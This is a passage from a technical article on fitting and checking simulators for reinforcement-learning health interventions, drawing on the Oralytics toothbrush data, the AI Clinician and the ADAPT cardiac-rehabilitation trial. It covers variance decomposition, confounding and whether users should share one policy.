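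Suppose messages have no real effect in any state, and the simulator's estimate of the effect in each state has an independent normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 10 seconds. A policy that always sends would gain nothing in the simulator on average, which is correct. The best policy in the simulator sends only in states where the estimated effect is positive. Its expected gain in the simulator is 10/√(2π), or about 4 seconds per decision, but its real gain is zero.

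*Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (Muratore, Gienger and Peters, 2019) shows that a policy optimised in simulation looks too good on average, even if the errors in the simulator's parameters are unbiased. The paper calls this the simulation optimisation bias. Using such a policy on a real robot can damage it.

Over a sequence of decisions, optimisation can also steer users towards states where the simulator is too favourable. Dann and colleagues show that, up to a constant, the worst gap between simulated and real value is at most the total reward an agent could collect if its reward at each step were the simulator's error. They propose fitting simulators to keep this gap small, which in their experiments reduced prediction error in the regions that mattered by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. The guarantees still depend on coverage. They improve coverage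 by collecting more real data where the simulator is wrong, which a team can't do before its first participant enrols.

The lemma gives a rough limit on how much is lost by choosing the policy that scores best in the simulator. According to Lobel and Parr, that policy can fall short of the truly best one by at most twice the error bound, because the simulator may overrate the chosen policy and underrate the best one, each by up to that bound. In the example with g = 0.9, the shortfall is at most 4.7 out of 10.

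Learning after deployment doesn't always repair the mistake. In *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026), As, Tirumala and colleagues carried out more than 100 training runs on three kinds of robot. They describe a downward spiral in which the learner reinforces actions whose value it overestimates, which leads it into situations where its estimates are even worse. They reproduced this spiral with a simulated race car whose dynamics differed only mildly from those in training. Measures that stabilized learning included updating the policy more slowly and keeping the old simulated data.

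A learning policy may never try an action that the simulator underrates. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) points out that a model fitted separately for each state and action keeps the simulator's original estimate for any untried action. The Oralytics limits prevent this by giving each of its two actions a probability of at least 0.25.

### Why accuracy depends on the policy

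A simulator's accuracy depends on the policy being tested. The survey of model-based reinforcement learning gives a second version of the simulation lemma, whose bound combines the model's error on the logged data with a measure of how far the tested policy departs from the behaviour policy. A simulator fitted to ROBAS 2 could predict brushing without messages well, but that would not show how accurate it is for a policy that sends messages three times out of four.

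Checking a simulator under a new policy requires a real deployment of that policy. Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues at Amazon had two such deployments for *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts* (2026), which studies policies that decide how much of each product a major retailer should order. A new policy changes the flow of deliveries into warehouses, and past records reflect only the old policies. Their simulator replays the recorded demand, prices and delivery times, and recalculates orders, deliveries and stock under the new policy. They ran the new policy in the simulator with many different charges for using warehouse capacity, trained a forecasting model on the results, and compared its forecasts with what actually happened.

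One deployment was a year-long randomised trial with about 20,000 products, and the other covered about 100,000 products for three months.

| Deployment | Error of forecasts trained on simulated data | Error of forecasts trained on records from older policies |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 11.7 to 14.8% | 14.8 to 16.0% |
| Three months | 9.4 to 15.3% | 25.2 to 28.1% |

The ranges cover forecasts from one to ten weeks ahead. Simulated data from the right policy were more useful than real data from the wrong one, although in the year-long deployment the advantage was small compared with the statistical uncertainty. Adjusting the forecasts with early results from the deployment reduced the error by up to a further 2.5 percentage points.

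The simulator was much less accurate for individual products. In the year-long deployment, real orders were typically about 0.7 times the simulated ones, while sales matched almost exactly. Wang and colleagues suspect that practical constraints changed the orders in ways the simulator left out, but they could not confirm it. When the simulator ran continuously instead of restarting each week from the real state, the share of variation it explained fell from 0.47 to 0.12 for deliveries but rose from 0.81 to 0.87 for stock levels. Whether errors accumulate steadily, as in the simulation lemma's worst case, therefore depends on the quantity being simulated.

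The year-long deployment was randomised, so some products stayed under the baseline policy. Wang and colleagues simulated the new policy for both groups of products and compared the results with the real outcomes. The simulation was closer to reality for the products that had run under the new policy, which they take as evidence that measured accuracy depends on the policy. For the baseline products, however, they were comparing a simulation of one policy with the real results of another. They acknowledge that the difference between the policies would produce part of the gap even if the simulator were perfect. Simulating the baseline policy for the baseline products would show how much of the gap comes from simulator error.

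## Fitting a simulator that keeps the real differences between and within users

The Oralytics team compared simulated brushing with the ROBAS 2 records, found that its first simulator produced too little variance, and changed the model twice in response. The published checks show that the final simulator still made some users' brushing far too regular.

### The brushing records

Shetty, Morrison and colleagues (2020) describe the study that produced the data in *A Scalable System for Passively Monitoring Oral Health Behaviors Using Electronic Toothbrushes*. They recruited 36 people, balanced by gender, age group and ease with technology, and gave each an electric toothbrush paired with a separate phone. The final sample was 32 people who used the system for about a month and also logged their brushing in a diary. Trella and colleagues used 28 days of these records, with a morning and an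 evening brushing window each day, for a total of 1,792 windows. The system recorded no brushing in 675 of them (38 per cent), which appear in the data with a duration of zero.

Some of these zeros are probably recording failures. The diaries list 267 sessions that the system missed, and participants noted 85 connection problems. The diaries aren't fully reliable either, since four participants entered the same duration for more than 90 per cent of their sessions. But if all 267 sessions fell in windows recorded as empty, people skipped only about 23 per cent of their windows. A simulator fitted to these data counts a lost connection as a skipped brushing, although no reminder can prevent one.

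### Zero-inflated Poisson models

The team first fitted a single zero-inflated Poisson model to all 32 users. It generates each window's brushing in two steps. A weighted coin flip Z determines whether the user intends to brush, and a Poisson distribution then supplies the number of seconds Y:

Z ~ Bernoulli(p), Y ~ Poisson(λ), D = ZY

D is the brushing duration. The probability p and the mean λ depend on the time of day, whether it is a weekend, how long the user brushed the day before, and how often the user brushed in the past week. This version is stationary, meaning habits don't drift over time. A non-stationary version also uses the day of the study.

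All users shared the same weights on these features, so two simulated users could differ only because of chance and their own recent brushing. The simulated durations varied too little, both between users and within each user.

The team then fitted a separate zero-inflated Poisson model to each user. Each user now had their own average, but the simulated sessions of the more irregular users still varied too little, because a Poisson distribution's variance equals its mean. A user who averages 125 seconds per session gets a standard deviation of √125, or about 11 seconds, so 95 per cent of that user's simulated sessions last between 103 and 147 seconds. Across all brushed sessions in ROBAS 2, the standard deviation was 48 seconds, though that figure includes differences between users.

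A Poisson distribution suits counts of separate events better than durations, because the spread it implies for a duration depends on the unit. If the team had recorded brushing in minutes, a mean of two minutes would have implied a standard deviation of 1.4 minutes, or 85 seconds.

### Hurdle models

A hurdle model sets the mean and the variance separately. It also begins with a coin flip, but here the flip represents whether the user brushed, which is recorded in the data, instead of an unobserved intention. If the user brushed, the model draws Y from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and converts it into seconds. The team used two versions, one that squares Y and one that takes e^Y. In both, μ depends on the state, and each user has their own σ.

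In the square-root version, where Y is the square root of a session's duration, the duration has mean μ² + σ² and variance 4μ²σ² + 2σ⁴. With μ = 11 and σ = 2, the mean is 125 seconds and the standard deviation is 44 seconds, about four times that of a Poisson distribution with the same mean.

The logarithmic version can have the same mean and standard deviation as the square-root version, but its tails differ. It puts 2.5 per cent of sessions under one minute and 0.33 per cent above five minutes, compared with 5.2 per cent and 0.08 per cent for the square-root version. Oralytics caps the reward at 180 seconds, so the difference in short sessions affects the algorithm more.

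Trella and colleagues used hurdle models in the simulator but not in the learning algorithm. A hurdle model analyses the length of brushed sessions separately from whether the user brushes at all, and a message can change which sessions are brushed. Suppose that without messages a user brushes in six windows out of ten, for 120 seconds each time. With messages, the user also brushes in a seventh window, for 50 seconds. The average brushed session falls from 120 to 110 seconds, so messages seem to shorten brushing, although no session has become shorter and the user brushes longer in total.

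### Choosing a model for each user

In the final version, the team fitted three models to each user (a zero-inflated Poisson, a square-root hurdle and a logarithmic hurdle) and kept the one with the lowest root-mean-square error. The stationary simulator used these models for 14, 9 and 9 users respectively, and the non-stationary simulator used them for 17, 7 and 8.

This criterion measures only how close a model's predicted mean is to the observed durations. Suppose two models predict a mean of 125 seconds, one with a standard deviation of 11 and the other with 45. They have the same root-mean-square error, even if the user often brushes for 170 seconds, which is about four standard deviations above the mean in the first model and one in the second. The team had added the hurdle models because the Poisson variance was too small, but then chose between the models using a criterion that does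 not account for variance.

Measures based on likelihood, the probability a model gives to the observed data, do account for the spread. *Zero-Inflated Model Lab* (2026), which presents a tool for analysing ecological counts, compares Poisson, negative binomial, zero-inflated and hurdle models by the Akaike information criterion. This criterion favours models with a high likelihood and few parameters. For brushing data, an analyst would have to calculate every likelihood for the duration in seconds, since a likelihood for the square root of the duration isn't comparable.

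To simulate a trial, the team drew 72 users with replacement from the 32 fitted ones. Such a trial contains about 29 different users on average, many of them more than once, and none has habits more extreme than those of the original 32.

The trial lasts ten weeks, while the data cover four. The non-stationary simulator therefore rescales the day of the study, so that a trend that took 28 days in the data takes 70 in the simulation. This avoids extrapolating the trend beyond the data, but it makes simulated users' habits change at 40% of the observed speed.

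### Splitting the total variance

Let D_it be user i's duration in window t, m_i that user's average over T windows, and m the average over all N users. Each deviation from the overall average has two parts:

D_it − m = (D_it − m_i) + (m_i − m)

Squaring this gives the two squares and a cross term, 2(D_it − m_i)(m_i − m). Summed over one user's windows, the cross term is zero, because deviations from a user's own average add up to zero. Averaging over all windows and users therefore leaves

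(1/NT) Σᵢ Σₜ (D_it − m)² = (1/N) Σᵢ (m_i − m)² + (1/NT) Σᵢ Σₜ (D_it − m_i)²

The left side is the total variance. The first term on the right is the between-user variance and the second is the within-user variance.

A simulator can match the total variance in the data but split it wrongly between and within users, and even a histogram of all durations may not reveal the error. Suppose one real user brushes for 60 and 80 seconds, and another for 140 and 160. The between-user variance is 1,600 and the within-user variance is 100. A simulator that gives the first user 60 and 160 seconds and the second 80 and 140 produces the same histogram and the same total variance of 1,700, but its between-user variance is zero.

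### What the first check showed

Trella and colleagues generated 100 simulated copies of ROBAS 2 and compared their averages with the data. Durations are in seconds and variances in seconds squared.

| Measure | ROBAS 2 | Stationary simulator | Non-stationary simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows without brushing | 37.7% | 40.3% | 39.8% |
| Average brushed session | 137.8 | 131.3 | 134.7 |
| Variance of all brushed sessions | 2,327 | 2,393 | 2,253 |
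| Between-user variance | 1,416 | 1,699 | 1,400 |
| Within-user variance | 1,161 | 1,406 | 1,473 |

Fitting each user separately corrected the shortage of variance between users, but the stationary simulator then had 20 per cent too much. Variance within users was also too high, by 21 per cent in the stationary simulator and 27 per cent in the non-stationary one.

The within-user variance of 1,161 most likely describes brushed sessions only, although the printed formula covers all 56 windows per user. If a share p of windows has brushing, and those windows have mean M and variance V, the variance over all windows is pV + p(1 − p)M². With the figures for ROBAS 2, this is about 1,450 + 4,460, or roughly 5,900. The between-user variance of 1,416 and the within-user variance of 1,161 should add up to that total, but their sum is only 2,577.

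The learning algorithm receives a reward in every window, including the zeros. If the between-user variance over all windows is about 1,416, the within-user variance is about 4,500, so the standard deviation is 67 seconds instead of 34. After 70 windows with a message and 70 without, one user's estimated treatment effect has a standard error of about 11 seconds. A designer who used 1,161 in that calculation would get 6 seconds, and would expect the algorithm to learn almost four times as fast as it can. (The cap of 180 seconds reduces the real noise somewhat.)

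### Noise in the between-user variance

Even users with identical habits would have somewhat different averages after four weeks. Suppose users' true long-run averages have variance B, and each user's windows vary independently with variance W. An average over T windows then has a sampling variance of W/T, so the variance of the observed averages is, on average,

B + W/T

With the printed values W = 1,161 and T = 56, the noise is about 21. If both variances cover only brushed sessions, about 35 per user, the noise is about 33. If the between-user variance of 1,416 includes the zeros, W is about 4,500 and the noise is about 80. In all three cases, at least 94 per cent of the between-user variance reflects lasting differences between people.

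That conclusion depends partly on the windows being independent. If adjacent windows had a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halved with each further window, the noise would triple. The noise would also be larger in a shorter study. With one week of data and W = 4,500, it would be about 320 even if the windows were independent.

Fitting a separate model for each user counts this noise twice. The fitted model treats the user's four-week average, noise included, as the true average, and the simulated trial then adds new noise. The expected variance of the simulated averages is therefore about B + 2W/T. In Oralytics, the stationary simulator exceeded the data by 283, and this double counting accounts for at most about 80 of that. When there is less data per person, designers can reduce the problem by fitting all users jointly and moving each user's parameters towards the group average,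 with larger adjustments for users with fewer records.

The small number of users is a bigger source of uncertainty. If users' averages follow a normal distribution, a variance estimated from N users has a relative standard error of √(2/(N − 1)), which is 25 per cent for 32 users. The 95 per cent interval around the estimate of 1,416 runs from about 910 to 2,500, so the data are consistent with both simulators' values, 1,699 and 1,400. Reducing the relative standard error to 10 per cent would take about 200 users. More weeks of data from the same 32 people would hardly help, because the uncertainty comes from which people happened to take part.

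### What the second check showed

The other check tests each user's model separately. For every brushed session, it takes the difference between the actual duration and the one the model predicts for that state, divides it by the predicted standard deviation, and squares the result. The average over a user's n brushed sessions is

U = (1/n) Σ ((D − predicted mean) / predicted standard deviation)²

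If the model has the right spread, U should be close to 1. A similar statistic tests the model's predictions of whether the user brushes at all.

The printed formulas divide by the predicted variance instead of the standard deviation, and Trella and colleagues kept this in the journal version. The published results can't come from these formulas. In the statistic for whether the user brushed, the outcome is 1 or 0 and the predicted variance is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of brushing. If we divide by the variance, a brushed window contributes ((1 − p)/(p(1 − p)))² = 1/p², and a missed one contributes 1/(1 − p)². Both are at least 1, so the average can't be below 1, but the paper reports 0.81. If we divide by the standard deviation, the contributions are (1 − p)/p and p/(1 − p), and their expected average is exactly 1 if p is correct. The reported figures were therefore almost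 certainly calculated with the standard deviation.

| Statistic (target 1) | Stationary, average and 95% interval | Non-stationary, average and 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the user brushed | 0.81 (0.76 to 0.86) | 0.79 (0.74 to 0.84) |
| Duration of brushed sessions | 3.6 (1.9 to 5.3) | 3.5 (1.8 to 5.2) |

The first statistic is slightly low, partly because the team tested the models on the same data used to fit them. With five weights and 56 windows per user, even a correct model would score only about 0.9. The second is much too high. For the average user, the squared errors were about 3.5 times as large as the model predicted. Trella and colleagues describe the intervals as close to 1, although the second, from 1.9 to 5.3, lies entirely above 1. They do acknowledge that the models understate the variance of brushing durations.

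This can happen even though the within-user variance was too high in the first check. That check averages the variances across users before comparing them, whereas the second compares them user by user. Suppose two users have real variances of 900 and 1,400 and simulated variances of 130 and 2,300. The averages, 1,150 and 1,215, are close. But the first user's real variance is 6.9 times the simulated one and the second's is 0.6 times, so the ratios average 3.8. The first check also includes variation that the model attributes to changes in the user's state, while the second leaves it out.

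The users with a zero-inflated Poisson model probably account for most of the problem. If the statistic averaged about 1 for users with hurdle models, it must have averaged about 7 for the 14 users with a Poisson model in the stationary simulator. Their real sessions would then have a standard deviation of about 31 seconds, compared with 12 in the simulator. Trella and colleagues hoped to improve the statistic with non-linear models, but choosing among the existing models by likelihood might already have helped.

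The simulator was most misleading about the users who brushed most regularly. For a user who brushes in 62 per cent of windows, for 138 seconds on average, most of the noise in the reward comes from skipped windows, which count as zero. Raising the standard deviation of brushed sessions from 12 to 31 seconds therefore increases the total variance by only 11 per cent. For a user who brushes in 95 per cent of windows, the same change increases the variance by 74 per cent, so the algorithm needs 74 per cent more decisions for the same precision.

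### The simulator for the deployed algorithm

The team later replaced ROBAS 2 with ROBAS 3, a longer study that followed 31 people for 90 days. *Oralytics Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes how they fitted the simulator for the deployed version to this data. They used the first 70 days, the length of the Oralytics trial, so they no longer had to stretch a four-week trend to cover it. The newer toothbrush also recorded pressure, and the outcome became the seconds of brushing minus the seconds of excessive pressure. There was no brushing in 53 per cent of windows. The variance over all windows was about 5,600, similar to the 5,900 implied by the ROBAS 2 figures.

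The team again fitted one model per person and chose between the zero-inflated Poisson and the square-root hurdle by root-mean-square error. The zero-inflated Poisson was chosen for 17 of the 31 people in the stationary simulator and for 19 in the non-stationary one. ROBAS 3 sent no messages either, so the team had to add the message effects. The document has a section on checking those effects but none on checking the variance of the fitted models. The longer study reduced the error from having few days of data per person, but choosing by root-mean-square error could still favour models with too little variance.

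### A checklist for fitted users

These checks need only the historical data and a few hundred simulated copies of it. For each measure, it is worth recording both where the real value falls among the simulated values and how it compares with their average.

- Zeros: Compare the share of zeros user by user. An overall share of 38 per cent can mean that everyone skips about a third of their windows, or that some people never skip and others rarely brush. Find out how many zeros are recording failures, and whether the new equipment will fail as often.

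- Autocorrelation: Compare the correlation between one window and the next, between the same window on successive days, and between successive weeks. Also compare the longest runs of zeros. If a user skips 38 per cent of windows independently, the chance of a given week without any brushing is about one in a million, but real people go on holiday or lose interest. Shuffling a user's windows leaves both variances unchanged, so neither can reveal this fault.

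- Tails: Compare the shares of very short and very long outcomes, using the reward the algorithm will actually receive. For Oralytics, these would be the share of sessions under a minute and the share that reach the cap of 180 seconds. The first check on the ROBAS 2 simulator used uncapped durations.

- Per-user fit: List each user's real and simulated average, variance and U, and look at the worst cases before averaging anything. If one type of model accounts for most of them, change the model or the way of choosing it.

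- Held-out users: Fit the simulator without some of the users, and check whether their averages and variances fall within the range of the simulated population. With about 30 people, leave out one at a time. Also keep the data behind the simulator separate from the data behind the algorithm's starting assumptions. When Trella and colleagues based both on ROBAS 2, the algorithms hardly had to learn anything to do well. For the deployed version, they took the starting assumptions from a nine-person pilot and the simulated users from ROBAS 3. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) offers a solution for teams with only one study. Its simulator is based on 28 participants in a trial of activity suggestions, and the algorithm's starting assumptions for each simulated person come from the other 27.

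## Simulating responses to actions the data do not show

Participants in ROBAS 2 received no messages, so the models fitted to its data describe how people brush without reminders. Every message effect in the Oralytics simulator is therefore an assumption, no matter how closely the simulated brushing matches the records.

### How the Oralytics team chose its message effects

Trella and colleagues worked with experts in oral and behavioural health to choose plausible effects of messages, using two rules. A message's effect should be at most about as large as the effects of ordinary circumstances, such as the time of day or the previous day's brushing. Message effects should also vary between users about as much as the effects of those circumstances do.

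The fitted user models already had a weight for each circumstance. To get a population-level effect, the team took the absolute values of these weights and averaged them over four features and over all users with the same type of model. All of those users then responded equally strongly. For user-specific effects, the team drew each user's value from a normal distribution:

Δᵢ ~ Normal(Δ, σ²)

Here Δ is the population-level effect. To find σ, the team averaged the absolute weights within each user and took the standard deviation of those averages across users. They did all this separately for whether a user brushes and for how long.

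Because absolute values cannot cancel out, this recipe turns noise in the weights into message effects. If the time of day had no influence on whether people brush, the estimated weight would still vary by chance. With 28 mornings and 28 evenings per user, and brushing in 62 per cent of windows, its standard error would be about 0.55 in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The team's fitting method shrinks the weights somewhat, but their average absolute value would still be about 0.34. A message effect of that size would raise the share of windows with brushing from 62 to 70 per cent.

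The recipe also hides differences between users. If weekends have a weight of 0.5 for one user and −0.5 for another, their absolute weights are equal, so the spread is zero. If the weights were normally distributed around zero, independently for each feature, σ would be only 38 per cent of Δ, and about one simulated user in 250 would have a negative Δᵢ.

The resulting effects were large. ROBAS 2 users averaged 86 seconds per window, including skipped windows. In the simulated trials, the best algorithm averaged between 101 and 111 seconds, depending on the simulator version. Because it could send messages at most 75 per cent of the time, a message must have added at least 20 seconds on average in one version and 34 in another, including any carry-over to later days. Ten weeks of data from one user, which give a standard error of about 11 seconds, are often enough to detect effects this large.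 A team that assumes large effects will therefore tend to find that its algorithms learn quickly.

### Why baselines say little about treatment effects

A better model of brushing without messages would not have solved the problem, because users' average brushing times don't show how much a message would add for each of them. Perhaps everyone gains 10 seconds. Perhaps the people who brush least gain most, because they have the most room to improve, or gain least, because they never look at the app. All of these cases would produce the same records, even though the best policy differs among them.

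The form of a model can also create a relationship that nobody intended. If one user brushes in 50 per cent of windows and another in 95 per cent, adding 0.5 to the log-odds of both raises their shares to 62 and 97 per cent. With sessions of 138 seconds, the gains are about 17 and 3 seconds per window, so the same increase in log-odds adds about six times as many seconds for the first user as for the second.

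### What randomisation adds

If a trial randomises each person once, to messages or no messages for the whole study, the difference between the groups estimates the average effect. It doesn't show how much individual effects vary, because nobody is in both groups. A micro-randomised trial gives each person both actions many times. The analyst can then estimate an effect for each person and check whether it differs between mornings and evenings or fades after many messages.

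Noise exaggerates the spread of these individual estimates, just as it does for users' averages. If the true effects have variance V and each estimate has standard error E, the estimates have variance V + E². In a 12-week trial with two decisions a day, a person gets a message at about 84 decisions and no message at the other 84. With a standard deviation of 67 seconds per window, as in ROBAS 2, E is about 10 seconds and E² is 107. If the estimates for 28 people have a variance of 144, subtracting E² gives a V of 37, or a standard deviation of about 6 seconds. But a variance estimated from 28 people has a standard error of 27 per cent, or 39 in this case. The data would fit any standard deviation from zero to 11 seconds, so even with a randomised trial of this size, the designers would have to assume much of the spread.

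### Confounding in ordinary records

In most records, people had reasons for the actions they chose. Suppose a coach decides each day whether to send a user a reminder. Without one, the user would brush for 120 seconds on half of all days (good days) and 40 seconds on the other half (bad days). A reminder always adds 10 seconds. The coach can tell which kind of day it is, and sends a reminder on 80 per cent of bad days and 20 per cent of good days. Days with a reminder then average 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 130 = 66 seconds, and days without one average 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 120 = 104 seconds.

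In a simulator fitted to these records, a reminder would reduce brushing by 38 seconds, and the best policy would be never to send one. This error is due to confounding, because the kind of day influences both the action and the outcome. More records would only make the wrong figure more precise. An analyst could recover the true increase of 10 seconds by comparing days of the same kind, if the coach had noted the kind of day. If a coin flip had decided when to send reminders, the averages would have been 90 seconds with a reminder and 80 without, and the analyst would not have needed those notes.

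Anyone who learns responses from ordinary records therefore has to assume that the records include every common cause of action and outcome. Randomised data don't entirely remove the need for this assumption. *Harnessing Causality in Reinforcement Learning With Bagged Decision Times* (Gao, Lai and colleagues, 2025) makes it for a model of HeartSteps, even though HeartSteps randomised its suggestions. In the model, a suggestion affects people's commitment to being active only through intermediate variables, such as the steps they take in the next half hour. HeartSteps didn't randomise those steps, so if a good mood makes people both walk more and feel more committed, the model will overstate what extra walking achieves.

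### The AI Clinician

Confounding is a central objection to the AI Clinician, a 2018 system that learned from intensive care records how to treat sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It recommends doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. According to the survey *Beyond Prediction* (2025), it used policy iteration, which finds the best action for each state in a model of how states change. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) notes that the system's predicted gain in survival came from weighted importance sampling. Both the policy and its evaluation therefore depended on decisions that doctors had made for their own reasons.

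*Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) describes the AI Clinician's method in more detail and presents the system as a demonstration that reinforcement learning can produce useful treatment recommendations from patient records. But a fuller account of the method can't establish whether doctors acted on information missing from those records. A recent review, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, objects that models of this kind assume no unmeasured confounding, which is "rarely true". A doctor's overall impression of a patient, for example, may never enter the record. The review recommends treating most of the models' outputs as hypotheses.

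The outcome used as the reward can also distort the evaluation. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* studies drugs against blood clots in a registry of 129,000 stroke patients, whose outcomes depend on how ill they were as well as on their treatment. If doctors gave one drug mainly to milder cases, a policy that favoured this drug would get credit for those patients' recoveries. The paper tests for this by removing the part of the outcome that the patient's prognosis predicts and scoring the policy again. It presents this as a stress test, not as an estimate of the treatment's true benefit.

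*Beyond Prediction* also describes an attempt to apply the AI Clinician in emergency departments. Fewer than 1 per cent of patients there had complete data by the sixth hour, and 49 per cent received no treatment. The policy would usually have had to act on incomplete information, often before doctors had diagnosed sepsis.

Newer studies still rely heavily on retrospective scores. In *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, fitted Q evaluation gave the learned policy a value of 1.94, compared with 1.84 for doctors, in one database, and 1.82 compared with 1.71 in another. The confidence intervals did not overlap, and the learned policy scored higher at every level of severity. These intervals account for sampling error but not confounding. Agreement between the two databases is weak evidence against confounding, because doctors at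 different hospitals may respond to the same unrecorded signs.

*From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) reports how often its policy agrees with doctors, alongside measures of quality and safety, because the policy could not be tested on live patients. High agreement makes a policy look less reckless, but a policy that copied every decision would agree perfectly without improving care. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) adds that a policy can score well by closely imitating behaviour that had no therapeutic purpose. *Medical world models* (2026) warns that a wrong simulator can amplify such biases in policies learned inside it, and calls for prospective validation, meaning tests on new patients.

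### A simulator built on randomised suggestions

The designers of ADAPT, a trial for people in cardiac rehabilitation, had better data. Twice a day from Monday to Saturday, an algorithm will decide whether to suggest physical activity. It is meant to improve how people feel about being active, which a weekly survey measures on a scale from 1 to 7. About 75 people will use the algorithm for 36 weeks.

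*Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* describes the simulator. Its data come from a 12-week micro-randomised trial in which the app sent each suggestion with probability 0.5. The team kept 28 of the 43 people who had completed the trial, leaving out eight with too little data and seven whose feelings about activity were already very positive.

The models for walking and for feelings about activity are hierarchical. Each person's coefficient θᵢ is a shared average plus a personal deviation:

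θᵢ = θ + dᵢ, where dᵢ ~ Normal(0, s²)

The team chose a prior that rules out s = 0, so simulated people always differ somewhat, even where 28 people are too few to show a difference. They also shifted the priors for some effects slightly in the direction they expected. The prior for a suggestion's effect on steps has a mean of 0.03 standard deviations and a standard deviation of 0.08, so it favours a small benefit but leaves a 35 per cent chance of harm.

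In the simulator, suggestions can get people to walk more and to expect activity to feel better. But frequent suggestions can also make the app seem less useful and lead people to engage with it less.

To check the simulator, the team ran each person's model 100 times with the suggestions that person had actually received. They counted how many of the real measurements fell within the middle 95 per cent of the simulated ones.

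| Measurement | Share inside the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Weekly feelings about activity | 92.7% |
| Steps in the four hours after a decision | 89.9% |
| How people expect activity to feel | 93.8% |
| Engagement (app use, tracker wear, daily survey) | 97.7% |

The team then varied the strength of the effects. They measured strength as the gain of a well-informed reference policy over never sending suggestions, divided by the standard deviation of a person's total score without suggestions. The fitted simulator had a strength of 0.48, roughly a medium effect by convention. Making suggestions more of a burden lowered it to 0.28, roughly a small effect, and multiplying their benefits raised it to 0.81, roughly a large one. A real learner would gain less than the reference policy, which sees every weekly score and has no limits on its probabilities.

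In each setting, the team ran 200 simulated trials comparing five learning algorithms with sending suggestions at random half the time. At all three strengths, the basic algorithm and a version that also rewarded increases in the app's perceived usefulness were indistinguishable from random sending. Giving less weight to later weeks made the basic algorithm worse, and estimating a separate value for each week did not help.

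Only one algorithm beat random sending. It rewarded perceived usefulness and divided each weekly score among the week's 12 decisions, according to what happened after each one. Its gain was small when effects were small or medium, and clear only when they were large. In the fitted simulator, it sent suggestions with an average probability of about 0.53 in the morning and 0.47 in the afternoon, so it stayed close to a coin flip. The team chose it for the trial, which was sensible among the five, but the simulations give little reason to expect much benefit from learning unless the effects are large.

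### What coverage can miss

Coverage is a good check on ordinary variation, but it can miss large errors in treatment effects. Suppose a suggestion raises an outcome by half a standard deviation, but in the simulator it lowers the outcome by the same amount. Because the earlier trial sent suggestions half the time, the simulator could still get the overall average right. Its 95 per cent intervals would then contain 92 per cent of the real values, which is within the range ADAPT reported. If the effect were a tenth of a standard deviation and the simulator again reversed it, coverage would be 94.9 per cent, too close to 95 to reveal the error in practice. ADAPT also checked its models on the same measurements used to fit them, which makes good coverage easier to achieve.

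A better check is to estimate the treatment effect in the simulated data with the same method as in the real trial and compare the two estimates. With 28 people and 84 suggestions each, the average effect has a standard error of about 0.03 standard deviations, so even the reversed effect of 0.1 standard deviations would be detectable. The team could make the same comparison separately for mornings and afternoons, and for people who had recently received few or many suggestions.

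Neither check covers histories that the trial hardly ever produced. The 28 people supplied 336 weeks of data, with 14 decisions per week. The chance that all 14 decisions in a week bring a suggestion is 1 in 16,384, so the data almost certainly contain no such week. A week without suggestions is just as unlikely, yet the team reports every algorithm's gain relative to 36 such weeks. The comparison with random sending has more support, because the earlier trial also sent suggestions at random and the best algorithm stayed close to random sending, but it still extrapolates from 12 weeks of data per person to 36.

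### Using the same data twice

A simulated test can also be too easy because the algorithm starts with information about the effects it is supposed to learn. This happened when Trella and colleagues based both the simulator and the algorithms' starting assumptions on ROBAS 2. In a Bayesian algorithm, these assumptions form the prior, an initial estimate of each effect and the uncertainty of that estimate.

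To see why this double use is misleading, suppose the real effect of a message is 6 seconds but an earlier study estimates 16. A simulator built from that study sets the effect at 16 seconds, and an algorithm with a prior from the same study starts with the same estimate. That estimate is correct from the first day in the simulation but 10 seconds too high at the start of deployment. If the prior has a standard deviation of 5 seconds and ten weeks of a user's own data give a standard error of 11, the data get a weight of only 25/(25 + 121), or 17 per cent, and the algorithm's estimate would still be about 14 seconds on average. In the simulation, a strong prior and very little exploration would have looked ideal.

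The ADAPT team left each simulated person out of the data used to set that person's prior. For the simulated trials, they also reset the policy's initial estimates to zero and made them much more uncertain. When they changed the strength of the effects, they kept the priors the same, much as if the new participants responded differently from the earlier ones.

The simulator and the prior still share some data, because the hierarchical models pull each simulated person towards the average of all 28, and the prior comes from the other 27. The simulator and the algorithms also share a causal diagram that experts drew. The diagram determines how suggestions work in the simulator and which variables the winning algorithm uses to divide up the weekly score. If suggestions actually work differently, the algorithm could lose its advantage, and leaving people out of the prior would not reveal this.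 *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* acknowledges the dependence on the diagram and calls for sensitivity analyses and checks after deployment. The team could also test the algorithm beforehand in a simulator with a different causal structure.

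## Deciding whether users should share one policy

An algorithm learns fastest by pooling everyone's data into one policy if all users respond to messages in much the same way, but if messages help some users and annoy others, a shared policy makes the wrong choices for some of them. The better design depends on how much the effects differ between users and how precisely the algorithm can estimate each user's effect. A simulator that gets these two quantities wrong can make the worse design look better.

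### What personalising gains and loses

Suppose users' treatment effects b follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance t². The algorithm's estimate b̂ of each user's effect equals b plus a normal error with mean 0 and variance v. Sending messages to everyone gains an average of m per user compared with never sending them.

A personalised policy sends messages only to users with a positive estimate. The estimates have variance s² = t² + v, and only the share t²/s² of it reflects real differences. Users with the estimate b̂ therefore have an average true effect of

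m + (t²/s²)(b̂ − m)

Now write b̂ as m + sZ, where Z has a standard normal distribution. The average true effect becomes m + (t²/s)Z, and the estimate is positive when Z is above −m/s. Averaging over all users, and counting zero for those who get no messages, gives

gain = m Φ(m/s) + (t²/s) φ(m/s)

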